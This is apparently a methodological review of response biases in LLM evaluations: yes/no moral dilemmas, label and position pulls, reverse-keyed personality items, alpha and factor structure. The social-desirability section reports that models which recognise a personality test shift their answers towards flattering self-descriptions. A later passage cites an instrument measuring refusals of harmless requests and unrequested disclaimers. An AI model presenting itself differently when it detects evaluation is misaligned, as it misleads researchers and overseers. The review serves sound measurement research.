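Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the action when "yes" favours it, as in "Do you approve?". Let p₋ be the share that favour it when "no" does, as in "Do you oppose?". If the model favours the action with a tendency t, and a pull h towards "yes" acts equally in both questions, then p₊ = t + h and p₋ = t − h. The sum removes the pull and the difference removes the tendency:

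z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 2t − 1

b = p₊ − p₋ = 2h

The stance z runs from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The bias b is −1 for a model that always answers "no" and +1 for one that always answers "yes".

For example, suppose a model says "yes" to 30% of the approve questions and 10% of the oppose questions. Then p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.9, which gives z = 0.2 and b = −0.6. The model leans slightly towards the action and strongly towards "no". A researcher who asked only the approve question would report 30% support, and one who asked only the oppose question would report 90%.

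### Splitting the bias by print order

Both questions so far list "yes" before "no". Adding "Answer only with no or yes" gives a 2 × 2 design of verb by order, with a value of b for each order. Let w be the pull towards the word "yes" and o the pull towards the first option. They add up when "yes" comes first and work against each other when "no" comes first:

b (yes first) = w + o

b (no first) = w − o

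Therefore, w is half the sum of the two values, and o is half their difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, Huang estimated w at −0.696 and o at −0.212, so the model favored the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last. With "yes" first, the usual order, the two biases add to give b = −0.908. With "no" first, they partly cancel, and b = −0.696 + 0.212 = −0.484. Since the share of "yes" answers is (1 + b)/2, the model said "no" about 95% of the time in the usual order and 74% in the reverse order.

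The table gives the same split for other models, all without reasoning. The values for "no" first follow from the two pulls.

| Model | b, "yes" first | b, "no" first | Word pull | Position pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.48 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
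| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In the usual order, with "yes" before "no", Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both appear to have a severe "no" bias. Reversing the order almost removes the bias in Haiku and roughly halves it in Sonnet 4.5. Haiku still prefers the word "no", but its preference for the last option now pulls it towards "yes" about as strongly.

The same thing happened with question pairs taken from Cheung and colleagues or written in their style. The "no" bias here is the share of pairs in which a model said "no" to both questions minus the share in which it said "yes" to both. Reversing the order lowered it from 0.94 to 0.22 for Haiku, but only from 0.94 to 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5. This shows that two models with the same "no" bias on these questions can have it for different reasons, though it does not explain Cheung and colleagues' result, because they tested other models.

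The estimates for Sonnet 4.5 are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Nearly all its replies contained a usable answer when "yes" came first. When "no" came first, 26% of replies to approve questions and 44% of replies to oppose questions had no usable answer. Huang used only complete sets of four cells, which left 736 of 1,728 sets. If the model withheld answers more often on certain dilemmas, the remaining sets are not a representative sample.

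### Neutral labels and attachment to a verdict

The pull toward the word "no" could still come from the word itself or from a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these two causes by replacing the words with arbitrary labels, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". Crossing the verb, the label that stands for "yes" and the order of the options gives a 2 × 2 × 2 design.

Code the answer as Y = +1 if it means "yes" and −1 if it means "no". Code the factors in the same way: V = +1 for "approve", L = +1 when A stands for "yes", and O = +1 when the "yes" option comes first. Four averages over the eight cells then separate the effects:

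- Stance is the mean of V × Y.
- Label pull is the mean of L × Y.
- Position pull is the mean of O × Y.
- Verdict attachment is the mean of Y.

If a model always replies "A", its answer means "yes" in half the cells and "no" in the other half, so its verdict attachment is 0 and its label pull is +1. A model that says "yes" to every question, whichever letter stands for it and wherever it appears, has a verdict attachment of +1 and scores 0 on the other measures. Counterbalancing labels and order cannot remove this tendency to say "yes", because it follows the meaning of the answer. Here is the verdict attachment of four models without reasoning, for three pairs of labels.

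| Model | A and B | 1 and 2 | + and − |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.26 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | +0.42 | +0.38 | +0.39 |

Sonnet 4.5 shows little preference for either verdict, so its strong preference for "no" comes mostly from the word. The label pulls support this. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", the pull toward "I do not" was 0.60, although that estimate rests on only nine dilemmas.

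Even arbitrary labels had some pull. Sonnet 4.5 favoured B over A by 0.40 and 2 over 1 by 0.23. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and argued that earlier conclusions about models' morality did not hold up. In the eight-cell design, a preference for B counts as a label pull and does not affect the stance.

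GPT-5.6-Luna has the opposite profile. Its flip contrast of −0.08 would pass an ordinary audit, but its verdict attachment was +0.42 when the labels were A and B. This means it chose the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, averaged across questions asking whether it approved of an action and questions asking whether it opposed the same action.

Huang describes this attachment as hidden beneath the near-zero flip contrast. That reading assumes that the attachment is also present when Luna answers in plain words, where something would have to cancel it, such as a pull of about 0.45 towards the word "no". The other label pairs show no such pull. With the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" as labels, Luna's label pull was +0.02 and its verdict attachment +0.36. With "I do" and "I do not", the label pull was +0.29, which is in the wrong direction to cancel the attachment. The attachment may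 therefore arise only when the prompt makes the model translate its answer into a code.

### Whether "approve" and "oppose" are opposites

The method treats approving and opposing as complements, so "yes" to one should mean "no" to the other. But a person who sees strong reasons on both sides might reasonably accept both descriptions, or neither. Random answers from someone with no preference aren't a problem, because b still averages 0. However, someone who consistently accepts both descriptions would be indistinguishable from someone biased toward the affirmative verdict.

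To test the assumption, Huang repeated the battery on three models with a different kind of flip. The new pairs reword the whole question instead of replacing one verb, so that "yes" favours the action in one version and the rule in the other. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with A and B, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with 1 and 2. All three of its new estimates were too small to distinguish from zero. Its flip contrast in plain words grew from −0.08 to −0.35, so Luna appears biased towards "no" with the new pairs but not with the original ones.

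Ordinary variation between runs does not explain the change. When Huang sent the same prompts again days later, Luna gave the same answer to 85.6% of them, and its average stance on them moved by only 0.001.

Huang gives several arguments against the idea that ambivalence causes the "no" bias. Models nearly always commit to a course of action when they answer in their own words. The bias mostly disappears when arbitrary labels replace "yes" and "no". GPT-5.4 mini is close to indifferent on almost as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5, yet it has hardly any pull towards "no". These are good arguments about the pull towards the word "no", but they do not apply to Luna's tendency to affirm both "approve" and "oppose". Ambivalence could still explain that tendency, which is consistent with the tendency's decline under the recast questions. The +0.42 should be cited with the approve/oppose wording that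 produced it.

### A small bias can mean robustness or saturation

A model that strongly favours one side of each dilemma can show almost no measured bias even if wording affects it a great deal. Its answers are saturated, like those of Qwen3-4B in the question-order audit, so a push towards the answer it already favours can hardly change the result, and a small push the other way changes it very little. The measured bias therefore depends on the choice of dilemmas, and two models with the same average bias may differ in how easily wording sways them.

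To deal with this, Huang needed a measure of stance that did not involve a yes or no answer. The models rated how acceptable each of the two courses was, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and the difference between the ratings gives a stance θ between −1 and +1. Ratings have response biases of their own, so Huang averaged them over different wordings and scale directions. The next step was to fit two parameters to each model's answers:

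p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The parameter m is the model's susceptibility, the distance by which the form of the question shifts its effective stance. The parameter s describes how gradually the answers change as the stance changes, so a small s means a decisive model.

With m = −0.1 and s = 0.2, a dilemma where the model is indifferent (θ = 0) gives p₊ = 0.38 and p₋ = 0.62, so b is −0.24. A dilemma where the model strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8) gives p₊ = 0.97 and p₋ = 0.99, so b is only −0.02, although the susceptibility is the same. When the model is exactly indifferent, b depends only on the ratio m/s.

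Three configurations with nearly the same small word pull turn out to be quite different:

| Configuration | Average word pull | Dilemmas near indifference | m/s, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | 17 of 18 | −0.10 (−0.44 to +0.23) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.06 | 3 of 18 | −1.19 (−1.49 to 0.00) |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.06 | 7 of 18 | −0.71 (−3.53 to +0.15) |

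GPT-5.4 mini showed no pull towards either word, despite ample opportunity. Huang calls it robust, but the interval still allows a moderate bias, and the model's verdict attachment of +0.22 with A and B shows that it is not robust in every respect. Gemini 3 Flash answered most of the dilemmas decisively. Its fitted ratio implies a b of about −0.53 on a dilemma where it was indifferent, partly offset by a preference for the first option. Opus 5 was so decisive that the data do not show whether it favours either word.

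Huang tested the fit on Claude Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas, recording the predictions before decoding the yes or no answers. The fit predicted an average word pull of −0.44 and an average position pull of −0.37, close to the measured −0.49 and −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20 for word and 0.39 for position), so errors on different dilemmas partly cancelled in the averages. For position, assuming the old average of −0.33 would have been more accurate. The fit is more useful for warning that a low average may reflect saturation than for forecasting bias on new questions.

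### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's flip contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, and Opus 5's shrank from −0.32 to −0.04 at maximum effort. But reasoning did not reduce every bias. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort reduced the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word pull at about −0.15. In GPT-5.4 mini, the flip contrast rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

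As Luna's reasoning effort increased from none to low to high, its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22, but its flip contrast hardly changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09). A researcher who used only the flip test would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

The requested effort is also a poor guide to how much a model reasoned. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of requests and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. "Reasoning on" and "reasoning off" can therefore be nearly identical conditions, and Huang recommends reporting the tokens used alongside the setting.

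### Answers in the model's own words

If requiring a yes, no or letter biases a model's answers, researchers can let it answer in its own words. Huang also tested models this way, asking each to state the single course of action it would take. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then classified each reply as for the action, against it or uncommitted. Because making the decision and classifying it are separate steps, researchers can check each for bias.

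The experiment produced 23,035 replies from 21 configurations, and both judges recorded the same commitment for 97.5% of them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to an answer, and the judges never recorded opposite sides for the 22,471 replies that both scored as committed. Reversing the order of the options given to the judges never changed a verdict to its opposite.

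Huang also classified 120 deliberately difficult replies without seeing the judges' labels. Huang and the judges again almost never disagreed about which side a committed reply took, but Huang and the GPT judge agreed only 78% of the time once uncommitted replies were included. Researchers who use this method should therefore keep "uncommitted" as a category, since forcing those replies onto one side would bring back the problem that free text was meant to avoid.

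Agreement between judges shows that the replies were easy to classify, but not that they express a stable judgment, because both judges read the same text and the question may have influenced it. Comparing the methods gives better evidence. Across dilemmas, the stance in free text correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87, and equally well with the stance from the balanced yes/no questions. Because these methods ask in different ways, their agreement is evidence of validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense. However, a correlation reflects only how the dilemmas compare with one another. It would stay the same if free text made a model 20 points more favourable to every action.

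### How precise the estimates are

Each contrast averages over at most 18 dilemmas, and Huang obtained the confidence intervals by resampling the dilemmas. In a simulation, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average and 63% in the worst case. The intervals are also not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Of 276 bias estimates, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about 14. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one clear bias. It is therefore well established that these biases exist, but a single estimate of 0.05 deserves little confidence.

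The models can also change while their names stay the same. Between June and August 2026, one measure of position bias in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the vendor describes the model identifier as a fixed snapshot. Huang could not identify the cause. The flip contrast on the same prompts was −0.273 both times. Researchers who collect different cells of a design in different months could mistake such a change for an effect of wording.

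### The same algebra applied to conflicting documents

Crossing also works when the competing influences are not answer options. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tested whether Google's small open model Gemma 4 e4b chose between two documents by the type of source or by the order in which it read them. The model read a short official guideline and a short, newer team update that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall".

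Swapping the documents alone cannot rule out that the model prefers the word "Waterfall" itself, so Fitch also swapped which word each source recommended, making four cells for each pair of words. The outcome e is the model's preference for "Waterfall" over "Agile" in nats, a logarithmic unit where 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

| Cell | Team update recommends | Team update comes |
|---|---|---|
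| e₁ | Waterfall | Last |
| e₂ | Waterfall | First |
| e₃ | Agile | Last |
| e₄ | Agile | First |

The effect of the source is (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/4. The effect of position is (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/4, and a positive value means the model favours the document it read last. A constant preference for "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four cells, so it cancels in both formulas. In a pilot without this balance, word preferences produced an artificial swing of 1.58 nats.

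With the most strongly worded sources, the source effect averaged +1.054 nats over 13 word pairs and the position effect averaged −0.265. The model favoured the team update and, to a lesser degree, whichever document came first. As with the word and position pulls in Sonnet 4.5, the two effects add in one order and subtract in the other. The update's advantage was 1.054 + 0.265 = 1.32 nats when it came first (odds of about 3.7 to 1) and 1.054 − 0.265 = 0.79 nats when it came last (about 2.2 to 1).

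The +1.054 effect has the same weakness as the word pull in a yes/no question. In these prompts, the heading and the sentence below it both identified the source and always changed together, so their separate effects cannot be estimated from the data. Huang could separate the components of the word pull by adding neutral labels, and Fitch would have needed similar additional cells to separate the effect of the heading from that of the sentence.

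Across ten prompt templates, the position effect always favoured the first document but ranged from −0.17 to −0.88 nats. Fitch concludes that the size of a position bias depends on the template and that nobody should quote it from a single template. But part of the range may come from the design. When the two documents had different wordings, Fitch averaged over both ways of assigning the wordings to the documents, which could shrink the estimate. This averaging was impossible when the wordings were identical, so the effect of repeating the wording is aliased with the effect of averaging. The experiment covered one small model and a narrow set of project-management terms. In plain yes/no questions, the bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 favoured the last option instead.

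## Reverse-worded items and the bias they expose

Swapping "approve" for "oppose" separates a model's stance from its tendency to favour one answer. Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items provide a similar check in personality questionnaires. A neurotic respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". If a respondent agrees with both, something other than neuroticism is affecting the answers. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses this check to compare 56 models with large samples of people.

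### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe the answer x to a single item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who leans towards the high end of the scale whatever the item says, and negative for one who leans towards the low end. The last term, ε, is noise in the single answer, which averages out over many items. The expected means of the forward items (F) and of the reverse items before recoding (R) are therefore

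F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait has opposite signs in the two means and the bias has the same sign, so half the difference gives the trait and half the sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's answers on a five-point extraversion scale average 4.2 for the forward items and 3.8 for the reverse items before recoding. Its trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, just above the midpoint, and its bias towards agreement is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. A researcher would call the model an extravert if they used only the forward items, which give a score of 4.2, but an introvert if they used only the reverse items, which give 2.2 after recoding.

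A scale that mixes the two kinds gives a score in between. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual recoded mean is

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

Three of the eight items on the Big Five Inventory's extraversion scale are reverse-worded (p = 3/8), so a quarter of the bias remains in the score, which would be 3.45 for this model. The bias cancels only when p is one half, so a test developer who picks mostly forward or mostly reverse items partly determines a biased model's profile.

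Meyer and colleagues showed this on 14 instruments (scales or tasks that each measure one trait) by scoring the forward and reverse items separately. Their index of average bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight models. Models were more biased on instruments about risk (0.51) than on those about personality (0.30). The researchers suggest this is because training text contains more about personality tests and how people answer them.

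All of this depends on recoding the answers correctly. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) corrected their earlier audit, which used models to simulate respondents to a 68-item employee survey. They had reversed 13 items in the human data but not in the models' answers. Fixing the mistake changed the ranking of the models but not the audit's main conclusion.

### Whether models differ in trait or in bias

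The two means also show what distinguishes respondents from one another. If trait and bias vary independently across respondents, then

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias and σ_θ² the variance of the trait. With enough items to average out the noise, F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b². Their correlation is therefore

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

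and the share of the variance between respondents that comes from bias is

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

If people differ only in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, so ρ is −1 and the bias share is 0. If they differ only in bias, those with high forward means also have high reverse means, so ρ is +1 and the bias share is 1.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five inventory with 300 items and nearly equal numbers of forward and reverse items for each trait. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, of which 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 were proprietary. They presented each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. The human data came from an archive of 20,993 respondents. The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse means.

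| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models whose answers varied | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| People | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

Bias thus accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models, depending on the trait, and for 9% to 16% of the variance between people. The estimates for models are imprecise because they come from only 56 models. The 95% intervals for the five correlations together span +0.42 to +0.88, which corresponds to bias shares of 71% to 94%, still far above the human figures.

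Five models gave the same number in reply to all 300 items. Without those models, the bias share is still about 78% to 87%. Poor handling of negation does not explain the result either. A model that overlooked the "not" in a reverse item would agree with both forward and reverse items, but leaving out the reverse items that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

Some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that sycophancy is the cause, since a learned habit of agreeing would push every model in the same direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split on yes/no questions, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

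### Why alpha rises when bias drives the answers

Researchers often cite a high Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a questionnaire works on models, but bias can also make items correlate. After recoding, a forward item contains the trait plus the bias, θ + b, and a reverse item contains θ − b. The covariance of two items is therefore σ_θ² + σ_b² if they are keyed the same way and σ_θ² − σ_b² if they are keyed in opposite ways. On a scale with only forward items, bias raises every correlation, just as the trait does.

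In an invented example, two groups of respondents answer a ten-item scale. In both groups, trait and bias have a combined variance of 1, and each item adds noise with a variance of 1. Bias makes up 90% of the combined variance in the first group and 10% in the second.

| Reverse items out of ten | Alpha, 90% bias | Alpha, 10% bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

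With no reverse items, alpha is acceptably high and identical in the two groups. With five reverse items, alpha falls to about zero in the first group and hardly changes in the second.

Meyer and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. They used the five Big Five scales along with 24 instruments that measure willingness to take risks. Some of these instruments were questionnaires, and others were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Tasks can have reverse-keyed items too. If the risky lottery is option A in some problems and option B in others, a taste for risk and a preference for the letter B lead to different choices.

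Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse items correlated −0.95 with the average correlation between items when models answered, and −0.41 when people did. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −0.52 on one task. Alpha can fall below zero because a balanced scale has more pairs of items with opposite keying than with the same keying (25 versus 20 for ten items), and bias makes the opposite pairs correlate negatively after reverse-scoring.

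The relationship held in ten prompting conditions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. The conditions differed in whether the model saw earlier items, whether it generated answers or the researchers read its probabilities, and whether the options appeared in standard or reversed order. Reversing the options on every item does not help, because it flips a position bias on forward and reverse items alike. Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale on only half of an instrument's items. This untested method should cancel a preference for a position or a number, but not a tendency to agree, which follows the meaning of the answer wherever it appears. Removing that tendency still requires reverse-keyed items.

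### How far the conclusion reaches

The bias share measures how much of the variation between models comes from bias, not how much of a single model's answers does. Suppose every model had an agreeableness of about 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and biases with a standard deviation of 0.2. The bias share would be 0.04/(0.01 + 0.04) = 80%, even though all the models were plainly agreeable and their biases small. In Meyer and colleagues' models, trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale and biases varied widely, but the bias share alone could not have distinguished this from the hypothetical case.

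The share also depends on which models are in the sample. Each model counts as one respondent, including different sizes of the same family, and half of the open-weight panel had about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. The ten proprietary models had weaker positive correlations between forward and reverse means, and their average bias was about half that of the open-weight models, but there were too few of them for a separate estimate of the share. If a panel's bias fell by half and its trait variance stayed the same, a share of 85% would drop to about 59%. Bias would still be the larger component, but trait differences would no longer be negligible. Size alone made little difference among the open-weight models, where the correlation between bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and never significant.

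The gap between the best models and people is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Proprietary models were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. They look worse compared with the average of all 20,993 people, which Meyer and colleagues prefer as a standard because it contains no response noise. But averaging also cancels real biases that point in opposite directions.

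Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar pattern in individual models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, they defined agree bias as the mean of the forward items minus the recoded mean of the reverse items, which equals F + R − 6 on a five-point scale, or twice Meyer and colleagues' b. Agree bias was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4. In a sample of more than a million people, the average was close to zero, but 11% had an agree bias at least as large as GPT-4's.

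Another objection is that reverse items may not measure the exact opposite of forward items. For example, someone can worry a lot and still keep their cool. Such a mismatch would weaken the negative correlation between the two means, but by itself it could only bring the correlation to zero, which corresponds to a bias share of 50%. Correlations of +0.61 to +0.81 require something that raises or lowers the answers to both kinds of item together.

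There is also evidence that models differ in more than bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including arousal, concreteness and morality, five times each. They divided the variance of the ratings into four parts: agreement between models about a word, each model's constant bias, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and noise. The distinctive ratings accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for valence (how pleasant a word is) to 34.0% for gender association.

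This part may still contain some response style. A model that prefers both extremes of a scale has no constant lean, so this habit would be counted as a judgment about particular words. However, a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 scales than from other models' deviations, which suggests a coherent pattern. Rating words also differs from describing oneself. The two results are compatible if models have consistent individual judgments that human personality questionnaires measure poorly.

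### Social desirability

Balanced keying removes only a bias that ignores the direction of the item. Some respondents instead choose whatever makes them look good, a habit called socially desirable responding. On a conscientiousness scale they agree with flattering forward items and disagree with unflattering reverse items, exactly as a conscientious person would. If d is the size of this push, then

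F = θ + d + b

R = 2m − θ − d + b

and the formula for the trait returns θ + d. No combination of forward and reverse items can separate the two. Meyer and colleagues accordingly note that social desirability counts as trait variance in their analysis.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, detected social desirability bias by varying how many questions a model saw at once. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models available in 2023 and early 2024. When GPT-4 received one question per prompt, its trait scores were between 2.87 and 3.64. With 20 questions per prompt, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its scores on the four more desirable traits rose. Conscientiousness, for instance, rose from 3.25 to 4.20. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Between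 one question per prompt and ten, the change was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognising that they are taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time when given five randomly chosen questions. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test also moved its scores in the desirable direction, even when the prompt contained only one question. The second finding is stronger evidence because the researchers changed only what they told GPT-4 about the test.

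They also rewrote the questionnaire in two versions, one with every item forward-keyed and one with every item reverse-keyed. GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 0.76 points on the forward version and 0.37 points on the reverse version. A growing tendency to agree would have moved scores on the two versions in opposite directions, so it cannot explain the whole shift. If that tendency explains the entire gap between the versions, the shift due to desirability is the average of the two, about 0.57 points, or three quarters of the shift on the forward version. However, the reverse items contained added negations, which may have affected the answers in other ways.

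Meyer and colleagues estimated traits by asking one item per conversation, the condition in which GPT-4's scores had been closest to the midpoint. Models might differ more in their apparent traits, or in how favorably they present themselves, when several items share a prompt. The pattern in alpha persisted when models could see earlier items, but the shares of 81% to 90% come only from items asked in isolation.

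One remedy is to have respondents compare equally flattering statements. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 30 such pairs, each covering two different traits. For example, "Am the life of the party" (extraversion) is paired with "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (openness). Their desirability ratings are 6.47 and 6.45 on a nine-point scale. The ratings came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose judgments of single adjectives correlated 0.95 with human norms. Respondents indicate on a seven-point scale which statement describes them better. A wish to look good raises the appeal of both statements about equally, so it largely cancels in the comparison.

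Okada and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with 50 personas whose Big Five traits they had specified. Each model answered as each persona twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a really good impression. Each time, it chose between the statements in each of the 30 pairs and also gave ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements. Simply counting choices would make a higher score on one trait lower the score on another, so the researchers estimated the traits with item response theory, a family of statistical models that relates answers to underlying trait levels.

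With ordinary ratings, the second instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction in every model. The pairs reduced the overall shift in every model, but some models still moved noticeably. The pairs also recovered the personas' specified traits less accurately, although most correlations were still 0.50 or higher. Part of this loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

The experiment measured how far a model can distort its answers when told to. It does not show how favorably a model presents itself when nobody asks for a good impression, since the "honest" answers may already be inflated. Researchers also need to counterbalance which of the paired statements appears on the left and which on the right, as they would the positions of any other options.

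### Factor structure

Alpha summarises each scale in one number. Factor analysis uses the correlations between all the items to identify a small set of dimensions, or factors, that could produce them. When people answer a Big Five questionnaire, the items form five groups, one per trait. An item's loading is the strength of its relationship with a factor, and the forward and reverse items of a trait load on the same factor with opposite signs. If the questionnaire measures the same traits in models, their answers should have a similar structure.

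Psychometricians call the full version of this requirement measurement invariance. It holds if two respondents with the same trait level have the same probability of giving each answer, even if they belong to different populations. Without it, a score of 4 may indicate different levels of extraversion in a model and a person.

Sühr and colleagues tested the structure with the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered it under 100 personas each. None of them reproduced the five groups, and only GPT-4 showed some separation of forward from reverse items. The researchers then measured how well two standard models of a trait fitted the answers, using the comparative fit index, on which 0.95 or more is acceptable. The first model assumes one factor per trait, and the second assumes three narrower components, such as sociability, assertiveness and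 energy for extraversion. These are averages across the five traits, with each item in a separate prompt for the language models:

| | Alpha | Fit with one factor | Fit with three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

All three language models have an alpha that researchers would normally accept, but none has an acceptable fit. Sühr and colleagues conclude that these alphas are not evidence of reliability, because interpreting alpha that way assumes that one common factor underlies the items. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites similar results from later analyses by Peereboom and colleagues, in which factors derived from human data fitted models' answers poorly.

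*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that such tests often fail in human samples too, especially across cultures, and so reveal little about models. The human row partly supports this, since neither of its fit values reaches 0.95 and GPT-4's fit is close to the human one on the one-factor model. But the objection does not explain the last column, where allowing three components brings the human data near the accepted standard and makes GPT-4's fit worse. When Sühr and colleagues added a factor for the tendency to agree, the human data fitted acceptably or nearly so, but the calculation reached no solution for any of the language models.

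The factor structure may improve in more capable models. In an exploratory analysis, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found that items loaded on the expected factors more often in larger, instruction-tuned models, and less than 45% of the time in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. *Position* (2025) points out that even a clear failure cannot prove that models lack a personality. It shows only that the human account of personality explains models' answers less well than it explains people's.

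Items written for models can give a more stable structure. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about tendencies such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. About half of the rating items were reverse-keyed. The responses yielded five factors, including verbosity and guardedness, with alphas of at least 0.93 and nearly identical loadings in the two halves of the data.

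The high alphas do not rule out response bias, because Contreras oriented each item by the sign of its loading in the data rather than by its intended keying. If a tendency to agree had made a reverse item move together with the forward ones, the scoring would have counted it in the same direction and alpha would have stayed high. Comparing the observed signs with the intended ones would show whether this happened.

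*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* investigated what the single dominant dimension in the models' responses reflects. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the dimension more strongly than 0.50, including questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis judged 300 of the items on six properties. Models at one end of the dimension were more inclined to agree with statements about inner experience and less inclined to agree with socially desirable ones. Together, the six properties explained only 22% of the variation in how items related to the dimension.

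A uniform tendency to agree cannot fully account for this dimension, because it would have made all the items correlate with the dimension in the same direction, and some correlated negatively. But the finding suggests another interpretation of Meyer and colleagues' bias. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both describe someone with feelings to manage. A model that avoids claiming any inner life could disagree with both, and one that readily speaks as a person could agree with both. The equations would give the first model a negative b and the second a positive b, even though both were responding to the content of the items.

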